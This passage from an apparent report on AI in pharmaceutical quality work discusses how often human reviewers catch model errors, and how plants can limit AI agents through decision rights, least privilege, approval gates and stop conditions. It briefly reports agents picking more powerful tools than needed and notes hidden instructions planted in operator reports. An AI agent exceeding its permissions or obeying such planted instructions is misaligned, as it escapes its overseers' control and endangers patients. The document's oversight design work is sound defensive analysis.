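A plan has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and the procedure for updates. If a new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a version that fails or to make a change that the plan does not cover.

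A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrates which changes need a new review, using the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Retraining the software on more data to reduce false alarms could fall within an agreed plan. Marketing it as able to predict instability 15 minutes ahead would be a new claim and need a new review unless the plan had included it.

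Gassenbauer includes these plans among the device industry's practices that could be useful to medicine makers. The two systems differ in an important way, however. Under draft Annex 22, a plant that retrains its vial camera would assess the change itself, retest the model if necessary and have the records ready for inspectors. It would not need a regulator's approval for each new version merely because the model is AI, so it has less need of advance permission than a device maker. (If the inspection method is part of the medicine's registration, a change may need approval for that reason. EU law already has a tool for agreeing such changes in advance, the post-approval change management protocol.)

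A plant could usefully copy the practice of fixing the new data, the retraining method and the pass mark before it sees the results. It could then retrain the camera every six months and use each version only after it had passed on fresh vials. Each version would be static while in use, so this would fit the draft as it stands. The method would not work for an LLM that a vendor hosts and updates, because the plant cannot describe in advance changes that the vendor chooses and may not announce.

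## How many errors human review catches

A firm that has too few cases to test a classifier thoroughly can have a person review its output instead. Draft Annex 22 allows this under certain conditions, but it protects patients only if the reviewer catches the classifier's mistakes. Experiments with doctors suggest that people often miss them.

### What a firm owes in return for less testing

Sections 3.3 and 10.5 of the PIC/S draft apply if a model's output feeds into a decision that a person makes and the firm has reduced its testing of the model. Under section 3.3, the description of the model's intended use should include the reviewer's responsibility, and the firm should monitor the reviewer's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under section 10.5, the firm should also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how much testing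 the model has had, this may mean reviewing or testing every output according to a procedure.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes this in Pharmaceutical Online as a trade-off in which the firm can test the model less but must document and monitor the reviewer as part of the process. He considers documenting and monitoring the reviewer harder, since few teams are as used to proving a reviewer's consistency as they are to testing software.

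Sorting deviations is an obvious candidate for the trade. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a "supervisory mode", in which AI recommends and a person decides, as common in deviation management and batch release.

The draft doesn't specify how much testing a reviewer can replace, or what share of the model's errors the reviewer has to catch. *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (The National Law Review, 2026) points out that the FDA wants an authorised person to clear every output of an AI agent but has not explained how thorough that review must be.

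### One thousand deviations

How many errors get through human review depends on the reviewer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 deviations, of which 50 are high-risk, and it gives five of those 50 (10%) too low a class. A quality officer reviews every classification. If she catches 80% of these errors, one high-risk deviation stays misclassified. If the model's answer influences her and she catches only 40%, three do.

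In general, the share of high-risk deviations that get through is

m × (1 − c)

where m is the model's miss rate and c is the share of its misses that the reviewer catches. Here that is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% for the first reviewer and 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% for the second. A model that ran without any review would be just as safe if it missed 2% or 6% of high-risk deviations on its own.

The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by overruling the model when it is right. The last row of this table adds a reviewer who is good at spotting misses but also downgrades five of the 45 deviations the model correctly rated high-risk.

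| Reviewer | Model's misses caught | Correct high-risk ratings downgraded | High-risk deviations that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 45 | 5 |
| Attentive | 4 of 5 | 0 of 45 | 1 |
| Swayed by the model | 2 of 5 | 0 of 45 | 3 |
| Attentive but too ready to downgrade | 4 of 5 | 5 of 45 | 6 |

The last reviewer leaves patients worse off than no reviewer at all, even though her record of caught errors would look excellent.

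The work is also monotonous. If the model never rates a deviation too high, the officer sees 955 lower-risk classifications, of which only about one in 190 is wrong. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 159 hours, or 40 hours per error caught if she is attentive and 80 if she is swayed. Like the vial inspectors, she could easily search less well because she so rarely finds anything.

The trade may not save much testing either. By the same calculation as for defective vials, a plant needs 149 high-risk deviations without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that a model misses at most 2% of them, but only 29 to show that it misses at most 10%. With the 10% limit, though, the plant must also show that the reviewer catches at least 80% of the model's misses, which takes 14 misses, all of them caught. A model with a 10% miss rate produces 14 misses in about 140 high-risk deviations, so the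 plant saves almost no testing unless it tests the reviewer with made-up errors.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

Medical researchers have given doctors wrong AI advice to measure something close to the share of errors a reviewer catches. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for one such trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

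Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the flawed-advice group did no worse on the three cases where its advice was correct, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. The scores differed this much even though use was voluntary and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

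The comparison group, however, had correct AI advice rather than none. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the help that correct advice gave, so the trial did not measure how far wrong advice pulled physicians below their unaided level. Everyone had the training, so the trial did not measure its effect either.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes an unaided baseline. In difficult cases, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw an inaccurate AI prediction. Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*. They told 27 radiologists that suggested ratings for mammograms came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced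 readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the errors or the cases. A real model's errors may be harder to catch, because a case that misleads the model may also be difficult for people. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without a working AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of these (22%) and agreed with the model's wrong answer in 93.

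Most of the 93 do not point to automation bias, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 changed from a right answer to the model's wrong one. At most 39 of the 120 could have been right without assistance, so even a reviewer the model did not influence at all would have caught no more than about a third of its errors. The pathologists were a weak safeguard against the AI's errors, although its assistance helped them greatly overall, correcting 477 diagnoses and spoiling 32 across all observations.

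This matters for the trade-off in draft Annex 22, because officers who classify 90% of high-risk deviations correctly may catch far fewer than 90% of those the model misses. A plant can expect the two rates to be equal only if its officers' errors are independent of the model's. A vaguely written report could confuse both the model and the officer, even if she ignores the model's answer.

### When reviewers do better

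Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that AI generally improved performance and that automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases of it to detect a difference. Time pressure did seem to make the consequences of the bias worse, since performance fell by more than the time limit alone would explain.

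*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's experimental medical LLM, in which human review worked well. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists who worked with the model mostly identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. The true rate may be higher than 6.5%, because that figure includes only the hallucinations that cardiologists noticed. The examples help explain why review worked. In one, the model claimed that a heart scan showed a feature that the scan report did not mention, which a cardiologist could check by reading the report.

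*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer at a pharmaceutical plant can check a flagged weight against the balance printout in seconds. But to verify a classifier's label of "minor", she has to go through the evidence and judge for herself, which is the work the classifier was supposed to save her.

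The document checker's most dangerous error is failing to flag a discrepancy. This is even harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong class, because it gives her nothing to disagree with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in settings such as aviation, people both follow wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems that the systems fail to report.

The mammogram study suggests that expertise in the subject helps reviewers catch errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, also found that doctors with a higher level of training were much less prone to automation bias, but its sample was small.

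Explanations are less dependable. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which a wrong AI diagnosis reduced participants' accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with an explanation written by an LLM. When the diagnosis was right, such explanations raised accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine when it came with explanations. A plant that adds written reasons to its classifier's screen shouldn't assume that this will help its reviewers catch more errors.

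### A person with a model, or the model alone

Reviewers also err by rejecting good advice. The best-known evidence on the overall effect of combining people with AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual scores. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the meta-analysis found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

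*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people improved on AI systems weaker than they were and typically made stronger ones worse. Combining people with AI lowered performance in decision tasks, such as classification, and raised it in content creation. The overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, so it seemed possible that newer systems or better experiments had solved the problem.

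*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's October 2026 update, covers 1,955 results comparing people using AI with people alone, and again finds a medium-sized benefit (g = 0.53). People using AI still do worse than whichever is better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results include a measurement of the AI alone, so the other 91% can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people added anything to the AI.

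The results vary so much between studies that the average is of little use for predicting accuracy at any one plant. The average also counts all errors equally. A reviewer who wrongly upgrades ten minor deviations and catches one contaminated batch lowers the average accuracy, but most manufacturers would still want that reviewer.

A diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues has become the standard example of physicians rejecting good advice from AI. Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone will probably soon provide better care in five kinds of cognitive medical task than physicians who use or supervise it. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) notes that nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulations,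 and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

A medicine plant cannot know whether review adds safety until it has measured the model alone, the officer alone and the two together on the same deviations. The draft's "no decrease" rule already requires the plant to measure the officer alone if the model replaces her. If she stays on as reviewer and the plant tests the model less, the plant may end up with none of the three measurements.

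### From the clinic to the factory

The clinical numbers do not transfer directly to a manufacturing plant. Researchers made 30% of the later mammogram suggestions wrong, and half of the recommendations given to one group of physicians in Pakistan. A plant would not approve a classifier with error rates that high. Most of the experiments also used written or simulated cases with little time for each, and wrong answers harmed nobody. A quality officer can call the filling line, ask for the pressure chart, or leave the case until the next day. She signs the record under her own name, and an inspector may ask her about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect automation bias.

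Other differences suggest that human review would catch fewer errors in the factory than in a trial. A physician in a trial sees six cases, while the officer may approve classifications every day for years, nearly all of them correct, which gives her good reason to start trusting the model. She also gets less feedback than a physician, whose patients come back if they don't improve, because a deviation that was classified too low may never be reviewed again.

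The direction of the effect probably carries over to plants, but its size there is unknown. In the experiments on pathologists, radiologists and treatment decisions, reviewers caught between about 20% and 50% of errors. A plant that assumes 80% in its risk assessment should have its own data to support that number.

### A fault that no single case reveals

Bhandari uses the example of a packaging site to show what case-by-case review cannot catch. An AI tool always rated the site's deviations medium or low. Each proposal, which also included a draft corrective and preventive action, looked reasonable to the people who approved it, and the fault was visible only in the trend across cases. The firm then tightened its change control and now requires a formal change and an assessment to use the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

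A second reviewer would have helped little, since he would have seen the same plausible proposal. The tool's average performance would not have revealed the fault either. In the worked example, the model misses five of 50 high-risk deviations, or 10%. That average would be the same if four of the five came from a packaging site where the model misses every high-risk deviation, and it missed only one of 46 elsewhere, or about 2%.

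Checking a trend takes little work. If 5% of deviations are high-risk across the firm, the chance that 59 in a row from one site contain none is just under 5%. A suspicious trend gives the firm a reason to have experts reclassify some of that site's cases without seeing the tool's answers. It doesn't prove that the tool is wrong, because packaging may have fewer serious deviations than sterile filling.

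### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can adopt a tool it could not defend on its merits on the grounds that a person will check the output, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, with both subject to public review before adoption.

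The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human reviewer does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. The US health research agency AHRQ says the assumption that human review is effective and consistent does not always hold. The policy brief *Human oversight done right* proposed that the EU's AI Act require empirical tests of human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it does not require evidence that they catch its errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, says such tests should measure whether people can use good advice and also ignore or correct bad advice.

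Green wrote about government, where the person affected by a decision may have no other protection. A medicine plant has laboratory tests, a quality unit and, in the EU, a Qualified Person behind the reviewer. Draft Annex 22 also provides for monitoring the reviewer, which many oversight rules do not. His objection still fits well here, because the firm is allowed to test less when it has a reviewer. Suppose full testing would have led the firm to improve its classifier until it missed 4% of high-risk deviations instead of 10%. Two of the 50 would then get through even without a reviewer, compared with three when the swayed reviewer checks the less tested classifier. The reviewer still helps, since five would get through the less tested classifier without her, but patients are worse off because her presence allowed the firm to test less.

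### Reviews that catch more

A firm that keeps a reviewer can raise the catch rate in several ways, but it has to measure the rate first. Romero-Obon and colleagues sensibly recommend logging every override, but the override rate alone is nearly useless for measuring the catch rate. In the worked example, the attentive reviewer changes four classifications in 1,000 and the swayed one changes two. Five misses are also too few to judge a reviewer by. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 40% has a 9% chance of catching at least four of them, and one with a true rate of 80% has a 26% chance of catching three or fewer. The plant also doesn't know about the misses that got past both the model and the reviewer.

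Seeded errors solve this. The plant mixes wrong classifications into the reviewer's work and counts how many she finds. With 30 seeded errors and a pass mark of 19, it would misjudge either reviewer only about 1% of the time. Plants already qualify vial inspectors on sets with known defects, and airports project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage. The clinical trials used the same method to measure automation bias. There is also laboratory evidence that it can keep people alert. In a 2007 study of visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Classifying deviations is a different task, though, and made-up errors may be easier to notice than real ones. A plant also has to keep false entries out of its GMP records, so it would do better to seed errors into copies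 of closed cases than into live ones.

In a **blind first judgement**, the officer classifies the deviation before she sees the model's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to AI if they saw its recommendation first. But less deference doesn't guarantee better decisions. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a randomised trial in 2026. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that people working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

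A stricter version would lock the officer's first answer and send every disagreement with the classifier to a second person. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent judgements from people and AI reliably beats either alone, so there is good reason to keep the two judgements separate for as long as possible. The locked answers would also give the plant a record of unaided human performance, which it usually lacks. However, the officer would still do all of her old work, so the classifier would save no labour. Using the method on a random tenth of cases would take less work, but it would directly protect only that tenth.

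**Warnings about reliability** improved physicians' scores in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three other LLMs of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effects. The light can also be wrong if the three other models share ChatGPT-5.1's mistake, and a falsely green light could make a reviewer more careless than no light at all.

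**Withholding doubtful answers** resembles the draft's "undecided" option. *Selective Prediction* found that hiding inaccurate predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 50% to 55%, still below the 62% they achieved alone. It also increased false negatives, but only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice. In a medicine plant, a false negative would be a dangerous deviation that the officer labels "minor". If officers take "undecided" as a hint that nothing serious is wrong, the option could cause the error it was meant to prevent, so the plant should test how they respond to it before relying on it.

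In **sampling**, experts reclassify some approved cases from scratch. This often misses errors that are rare and scattered. If five of the 955 lower-risk classifications are wrong, a random sample of 100 has only a 43% chance of including one of them. Sampling works much better when a trend has already given reviewers reason to suspect a particular group of cases. If a tool has missed one high-risk deviation in every 20 cases at a packaging site, a sample of 59 cases from that site has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

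## Deciding what a system may do without approval

Reviewers miss many of a model's errors, so a plant also has to limit the damage those errors can do. One way is to decide which actions an AI agent may take without a person's approval. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the user plans the work and asks the agent for help with single steps. At the highest, the agent does everything, and the user can only read its activity log or switch it off.

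Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, describe how a company can choose the setting in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers first rate what a system is able to do, from C1 to C5. The rating caps the autonomy the company may allow, which has five levels of its own:

- **A1:** the system carries out a single task when a person calls it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people do the work.
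- **A3:** it acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, or the company must be able to undo it or limit the damage.
- **A4:** it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves individual steps.
- **A5:** it runs under policies set in advance, without routine intervention.

The reviewers lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

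ExxonMobil runs two systems one level below their caps. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can check its output against an independent source and a sizing mistake cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues say the two cases show that the framework manages risk effectively. But they report no error rates, so the cases show only that a company can apply the framework.

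### Six decision rights

A single level of autonomy is too coarse for an agent that handles a deviation, because the work includes several kinds of decision. Drapeau distinguishes six kinds. The table applies them to the pressure drop in the filling room and lists the permissions a cautious plant might choose for each.

| Decision right | What the agent would do | Possible permission |
|---|---|---|
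| Observe | Retrieve pressure readings, the procedure and earlier deviations | Read widely, change nothing |
| Interpret | Conclude that the drop matches an earlier fan fault | Allowed, with the evidence attached |
| Recommend | Propose the class "major" and a repair | Allowed |
| Decide | Settle on "major" | Reserved for a quality officer |
| Execute | Enter the class, open a corrective action and assign the work | Allowed after the officer has decided |
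| Approve | Close the deviation or clear the batch | Never |

An inventory entry such as "AI used in CAPA management" (CAPA means corrective and preventive action) could describe an agent with any of these rights, so Drapeau considers it nearly useless for governance. He proposes that the plant instead write an "authority envelope" that lists what the agent can do under each right, which systems it can access, which actions need approval, when it must stop and who is accountable for the result.

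An agent can hold one of the six rights without holding those below it. In the table, the agent may execute but not decide, which suits a plant that wants to reduce its officers' paperwork while leaving the judgement to them. Observing must also be carefully distinguished from interpreting. An agent that retrieves every deviation from one room in the past two years is observing, but if it retrieves only those that seem related, it is already interpreting them.

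Changing a system's permissions also affects its reviewer. Suppose an officer has shown that she can check an agent that drafts recommendations, and the plant later lets the same agent start corrective actions automatically. Drapeau argues that the officer's qualification no longer covers the work, even though the names of the model and the task are the same.

### Why approval at the end is weak

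A reviewer can judge only the evidence she receives. In Drapeau's example of the missing sixth deviation, she could assess the other five perfectly and still approve the wrong conclusion.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent handles 1,000 deviations. In 40 of them, its search misses a document that would have changed the deviation's classification. In another 20, it finds every relevant document but draws the wrong conclusion. A reviewer who sees only the finished file catches half of the wrong conclusions and none of the failed searches, so 50 errors remain. If training enabled her to catch every wrong conclusion, 40 errors would still remain. If, instead of training her, the plant added a fixed search that lists every recent deviation from the same room and equipment, and this corrected 30 of the 40 failed searches, 20 errors would remain.

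Search software can push a document out of sight for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Pandey and O'Connell (2026) discuss an example in *A Multi-Agent Audit Intelligence Framework For CDMO Quality Oversight*. Gourav Pandey, a quality lead at the drug maker Takeda, built a prototype in his own time that helps people prepare audits of contract manufacturers. He tested it on synthetic data. It runs one search for exact keywords and another for similar meaning, then merges the two lists with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

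score = sum over both lists of 1 / (k + rank)

The constant k is often 60. At that value, a document that ranks first in the search by meaning but is missing from the keyword list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A document that ranks 20th in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and is placed higher. An old case filed as "differential alarm" could therefore end up below many mediocre matches for "pressure excursion". Pandey's prototype rescores the top candidates, but this cannot bring back a document that has already been excluded from them.

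Pandey reports that the method ranks exact regulatory clauses at the top, which is what an auditor looking for a known clause needs. Finding an old case that nobody remembers is harder. He considers confident, well-cited answers based on the wrong documents the central problem in validating such a system.

A plant can add a checkpoint after the search and before the classification. The officer sees the search terms, the filters and the number of results the software dropped, and can ask for another search. This takes time, so a plant might reserve it for sterile areas and other places where a wrong classification could harm patients. Without the checkpoint, a plant could meet the FDA's demand that an authorised person clear an agent's output and still show that person only the finished file.

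### Enforcing limits outside the model

An agent should not inherit the permissions of whoever starts it. A quality director can alter many records because of her role, training and responsibilities, but as Drapeau points out, an agent doesn't acquire these when she launches it. He cites preliminary 2025 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends giving AI systems their own permissions and limiting agents to what their task requires, a limit security specialists call least privilege.

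The plant should remove tools the agent does not need, because telling it to use its powers sparingly is not enough. Drapeau cites ToolPrivBench, a test published in June 2026, in which agents often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked. They did so more often after a tool had temporarily failed, and general safety training did not reliably prevent it. An agent without credentials for closing a deviation cannot close one, even if an operator's report contains a hidden instruction to do so.

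Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) extend this idea to whole applications in *Agent-Native Applications*. A written specification lists the agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and defines what they may do. One software layer checks the interactions between them, and another controls whether the application may add or reconnect components as it runs. The limits therefore don't depend on any agent restraining itself. Their prototype of selected parts shows that the mechanism can run, but it doesn't show how well a firm would write the specification.

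Applying least privilege to write access is almost always safer, but applying it to read access can hide evidence. An agent that sees only one site's deviations, for example, could miss that the same fan has already failed at another site. A deviation agent should therefore be able to read widely and write very little. Pandey's prototype has no write access to any regulated system, and a person must review every output before it enters a quality record, whatever the model's confidence score. This is a strong safeguard, but it gives up much of the labour an agent could save.

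### Gates, reversals and stops

An approval gate is software that holds an action until an authorised person releases it. A plant could put one before the agent enters a class and another before a corrective action changes equipment. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, so the plant, not the agent, should list the actions that need approval. Each approval should apply only to the exact text and action the officer saw, and lapse if the agent changes either. If nobody responds, the action should stay on hold.

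Too many approval gates defeat their purpose. Feng and colleagues expect that users who do little besides approve an agent's requests will become disengaged and approve them without much thought. If officers had to approve every search, they would get used to clicking through requests, including the few that matter.

Reversible actions need fewer approvals, but whether an action is reversible depends on timing. An officer can change a deviation from "minor" back to "major" in seconds, and the audit trail keeps both values. Once the batch has reached patients, that correction cannot undo any harm. A plant could therefore let the agent assign provisional classes without approval, but block the batch's release until an officer has confirmed them. It would also have to keep samples and other evidence until then, because staff may discard them if they believe a deviation is minor.

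An undo function also helps only if somebody notices the error. Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs to ExxonMobil's drilling data as reversible but warn that unsupervised repair jobs can introduce silent faults. Their system relies on both a supervisor who monitors outcomes and the ability to undo repairs.

The plant also needs to define when the agent must stop and pass the case to a person. For the deviation agent, sensible conditions include:

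- it cannot establish which version of the procedure is in force;
- two sources contradict each other;
- a tool keeps failing, since agents are then more likely to try a more powerful one;
- the deviation comes from a site or product that the plant did not include in its tests;
- the model's confidence falls below the threshold.

After the agent is stopped, the deviation should remain open and the batch in quarantine. The switch that stops the agent should run on software the agent cannot change.

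### Separation of duties and the second agent

Under GMP, one person investigates a deviation and another approves the corrective action. An agent can blur such divisions if it finds the evidence, judges its relevance, drafts the investigation, recommends a classification and routes the file. Drapeau notes that current GMP rules don't prescribe a particular separation of duties for agents, so the plant has to work out its own.

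Drapeau warns that a second agent used as a checker may simply have the same blind spot as the first. This can happen even when the two have separate accounts and instructions. If both use the same model, they are likely to misread the same vague report in the same way. If they also share a search system, neither will see a document that the system leaves out.

Suppose each agent misses 5% of high-risk deviations. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. But if the second agent misses 60% of the deviations that the first one missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. The second agent still lowers the miss rate from 5% to 3%, but that is twelve times the rate the plant would calculate if it assumed independence.

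The plant can measure how often both agents miss the same high-risk deviations by running them on many past cases with agreed classifications. Using a model from another company for one agent may reduce this overlap, although developers train their models on much of the same public text.

Disagreement between agents is a useful trigger for human review. When agents in Pandey's prototype produce conflicting outputs, the software shows both sources to a person, who decides. But agents that share a blind spot agree with each other, so the most worrying cases never trigger review.

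A fixed rule can be a better second check because it fails for different reasons. The plant could program its workflow software to reject any classification below "major" when a filling room loses pressure during filling. This would catch the dangerous "minor" classification that the format checks in Rombach and colleagues' design let through. It would not help with kinds of deviation that nobody anticipated.

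### When review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that review catches the error, and L the loss that the plant averts by catching it. Without review, the expected loss per case is p × L. With review, it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost of the review. A plant that wants to minimise its expected cost should therefore review an output if

cost of review < p × d × L

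If a system makes an error in 1% of cases, reviewers catch half of those errors, and each uncaught error costs €20,000, review is worth €100 a case. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, review is worth €20 a case.

Suppose an officer costs €60 an hour. She can do a ten-minute check that catches half the errors or a one-hour check that catches 90%. The table shows the net benefit per case.

| Error rate | Ten-minute check | One-hour check |
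|---|---|---|
| 1% | €100 − €10 = €90 | €180 − €60 = €120 |
| 0.2% | €20 − €10 = €10 | €36 − €60 = −€24 |

The thorough check is the better choice at the higher error rate, but only the quick check is worth doing at the lower one. A model can therefore improve enough to justify a lighter review but not enough to justify skipping review.

Reviewers also overrule correct outputs, and the plant should subtract the cost of these mistakes from the benefit of review. If an officer wrongly overrules one correct output in 200, and each mistake costs €4,000 in needless investigation and delay, the average cost is about €20 a case. If the system's error rate is 0.2%, this cancels the whole gross benefit of the ten-minute check.

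The rule is helpful for comparing ordinary checks, but it has serious weaknesses.

The plant may not know the error rate, p. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.2%, it needs about 1,500 cases without an error, and someone must have established the right answer in each one. Routine review supplies these checked cases, so a plant that drops it should keep checking a random sample and estimate p separately for each kind of deviation.

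**Errors may be correlated.** The value of d has to be the share of the model's actual errors that the officer catches. If she catches half of the errors that the plant deliberately inserts into her work but only 20% of the model's own, review at an error rate of 1% is worth €40 instead of €100. Errors can also cluster. Ten errors in 1,000 cases could be scattered over a year or all follow one software update. The error rate is the same, but ten bad decisions in one week could force the plant to recall several batches and leave hospitals short of a medicine. The total loss would then be more than ten times the loss from a single error.

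**Harm to patients may be irreversible.** Suppose a wrong decision could kill someone, and the firm sets L at €10 million. With d = 0.5, review is worth €500 a case if p is one in 10,000, and €50 if p is one in 100,000. To show that p is as low as one in 100,000, the plant would need about 300,000 cases without an error, so in practice the firm has to guess. The firm also saves the cost of the review while the patient bears the harm. An expected-cost calculation cannot make that fair or override a legal duty such as the Qualified Person's certification. The rule is better for deciding where to add review time than for removing the last check before a medicine reaches patients.

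### What autonomy levels measure

Published scales of autonomy are much older than LLM agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for controlling undersea equipment, from 1978. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that Parasuraman and colleagues later applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so the idea behind Drapeau's decision rights is an old one. The best-known scale of autonomy is the car industry's levels of driving automation.

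Newer schemes number their levels similarly but define them differently. Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. Zheng and colleagues define theirs by what the company authorises. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines them by how much of the program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The model then gains control over which branch the program takes, which tools it calls, and whether it continues with another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

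A plant might have a deviation agent that searches and drafts on its own but needs an officer's approval before it enters a deviation's class. The plant could remove the approval requirement, or keep it and let the agent write its own code to analyse pressure data.

| Scheme | Agent waits for approval | Plant removes the approval | Plant keeps the approval but allows self-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
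| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, user as approver | Level 5, user as observer | Level 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A4, or A3 if supervisors can undo the entry | A3 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth of five, multi-step agent | Fourth of five | Fifth of five, fully autonomous |

A regulation that prohibited "level 5 agents" would prohibit different systems depending on which scale of autonomy it used. The names of the levels can also mean different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares a scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, with one by Feng and colleagues, in which the user is the consultant at level 3.

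*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) instead classifies agents by the actions they can carry out on their own, such as running code, searching the internet or changing documents. This is more useful to a pharmaceutical plant than a single autonomy level, because staff can attach a control to each action. A level is still a convenient summary for managers, provided it is backed by the list of permissions.

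Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent operates. A change in the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. To determine the level, testers would first run the agent without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent reached a set success rate. This test fits poorly with their main argument because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on capability, whereas the certificate is supposed to state how much freedom the developer has given the agent. An agent that passes without help could still be set up to require approval before every action.

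### The case against full autonomy

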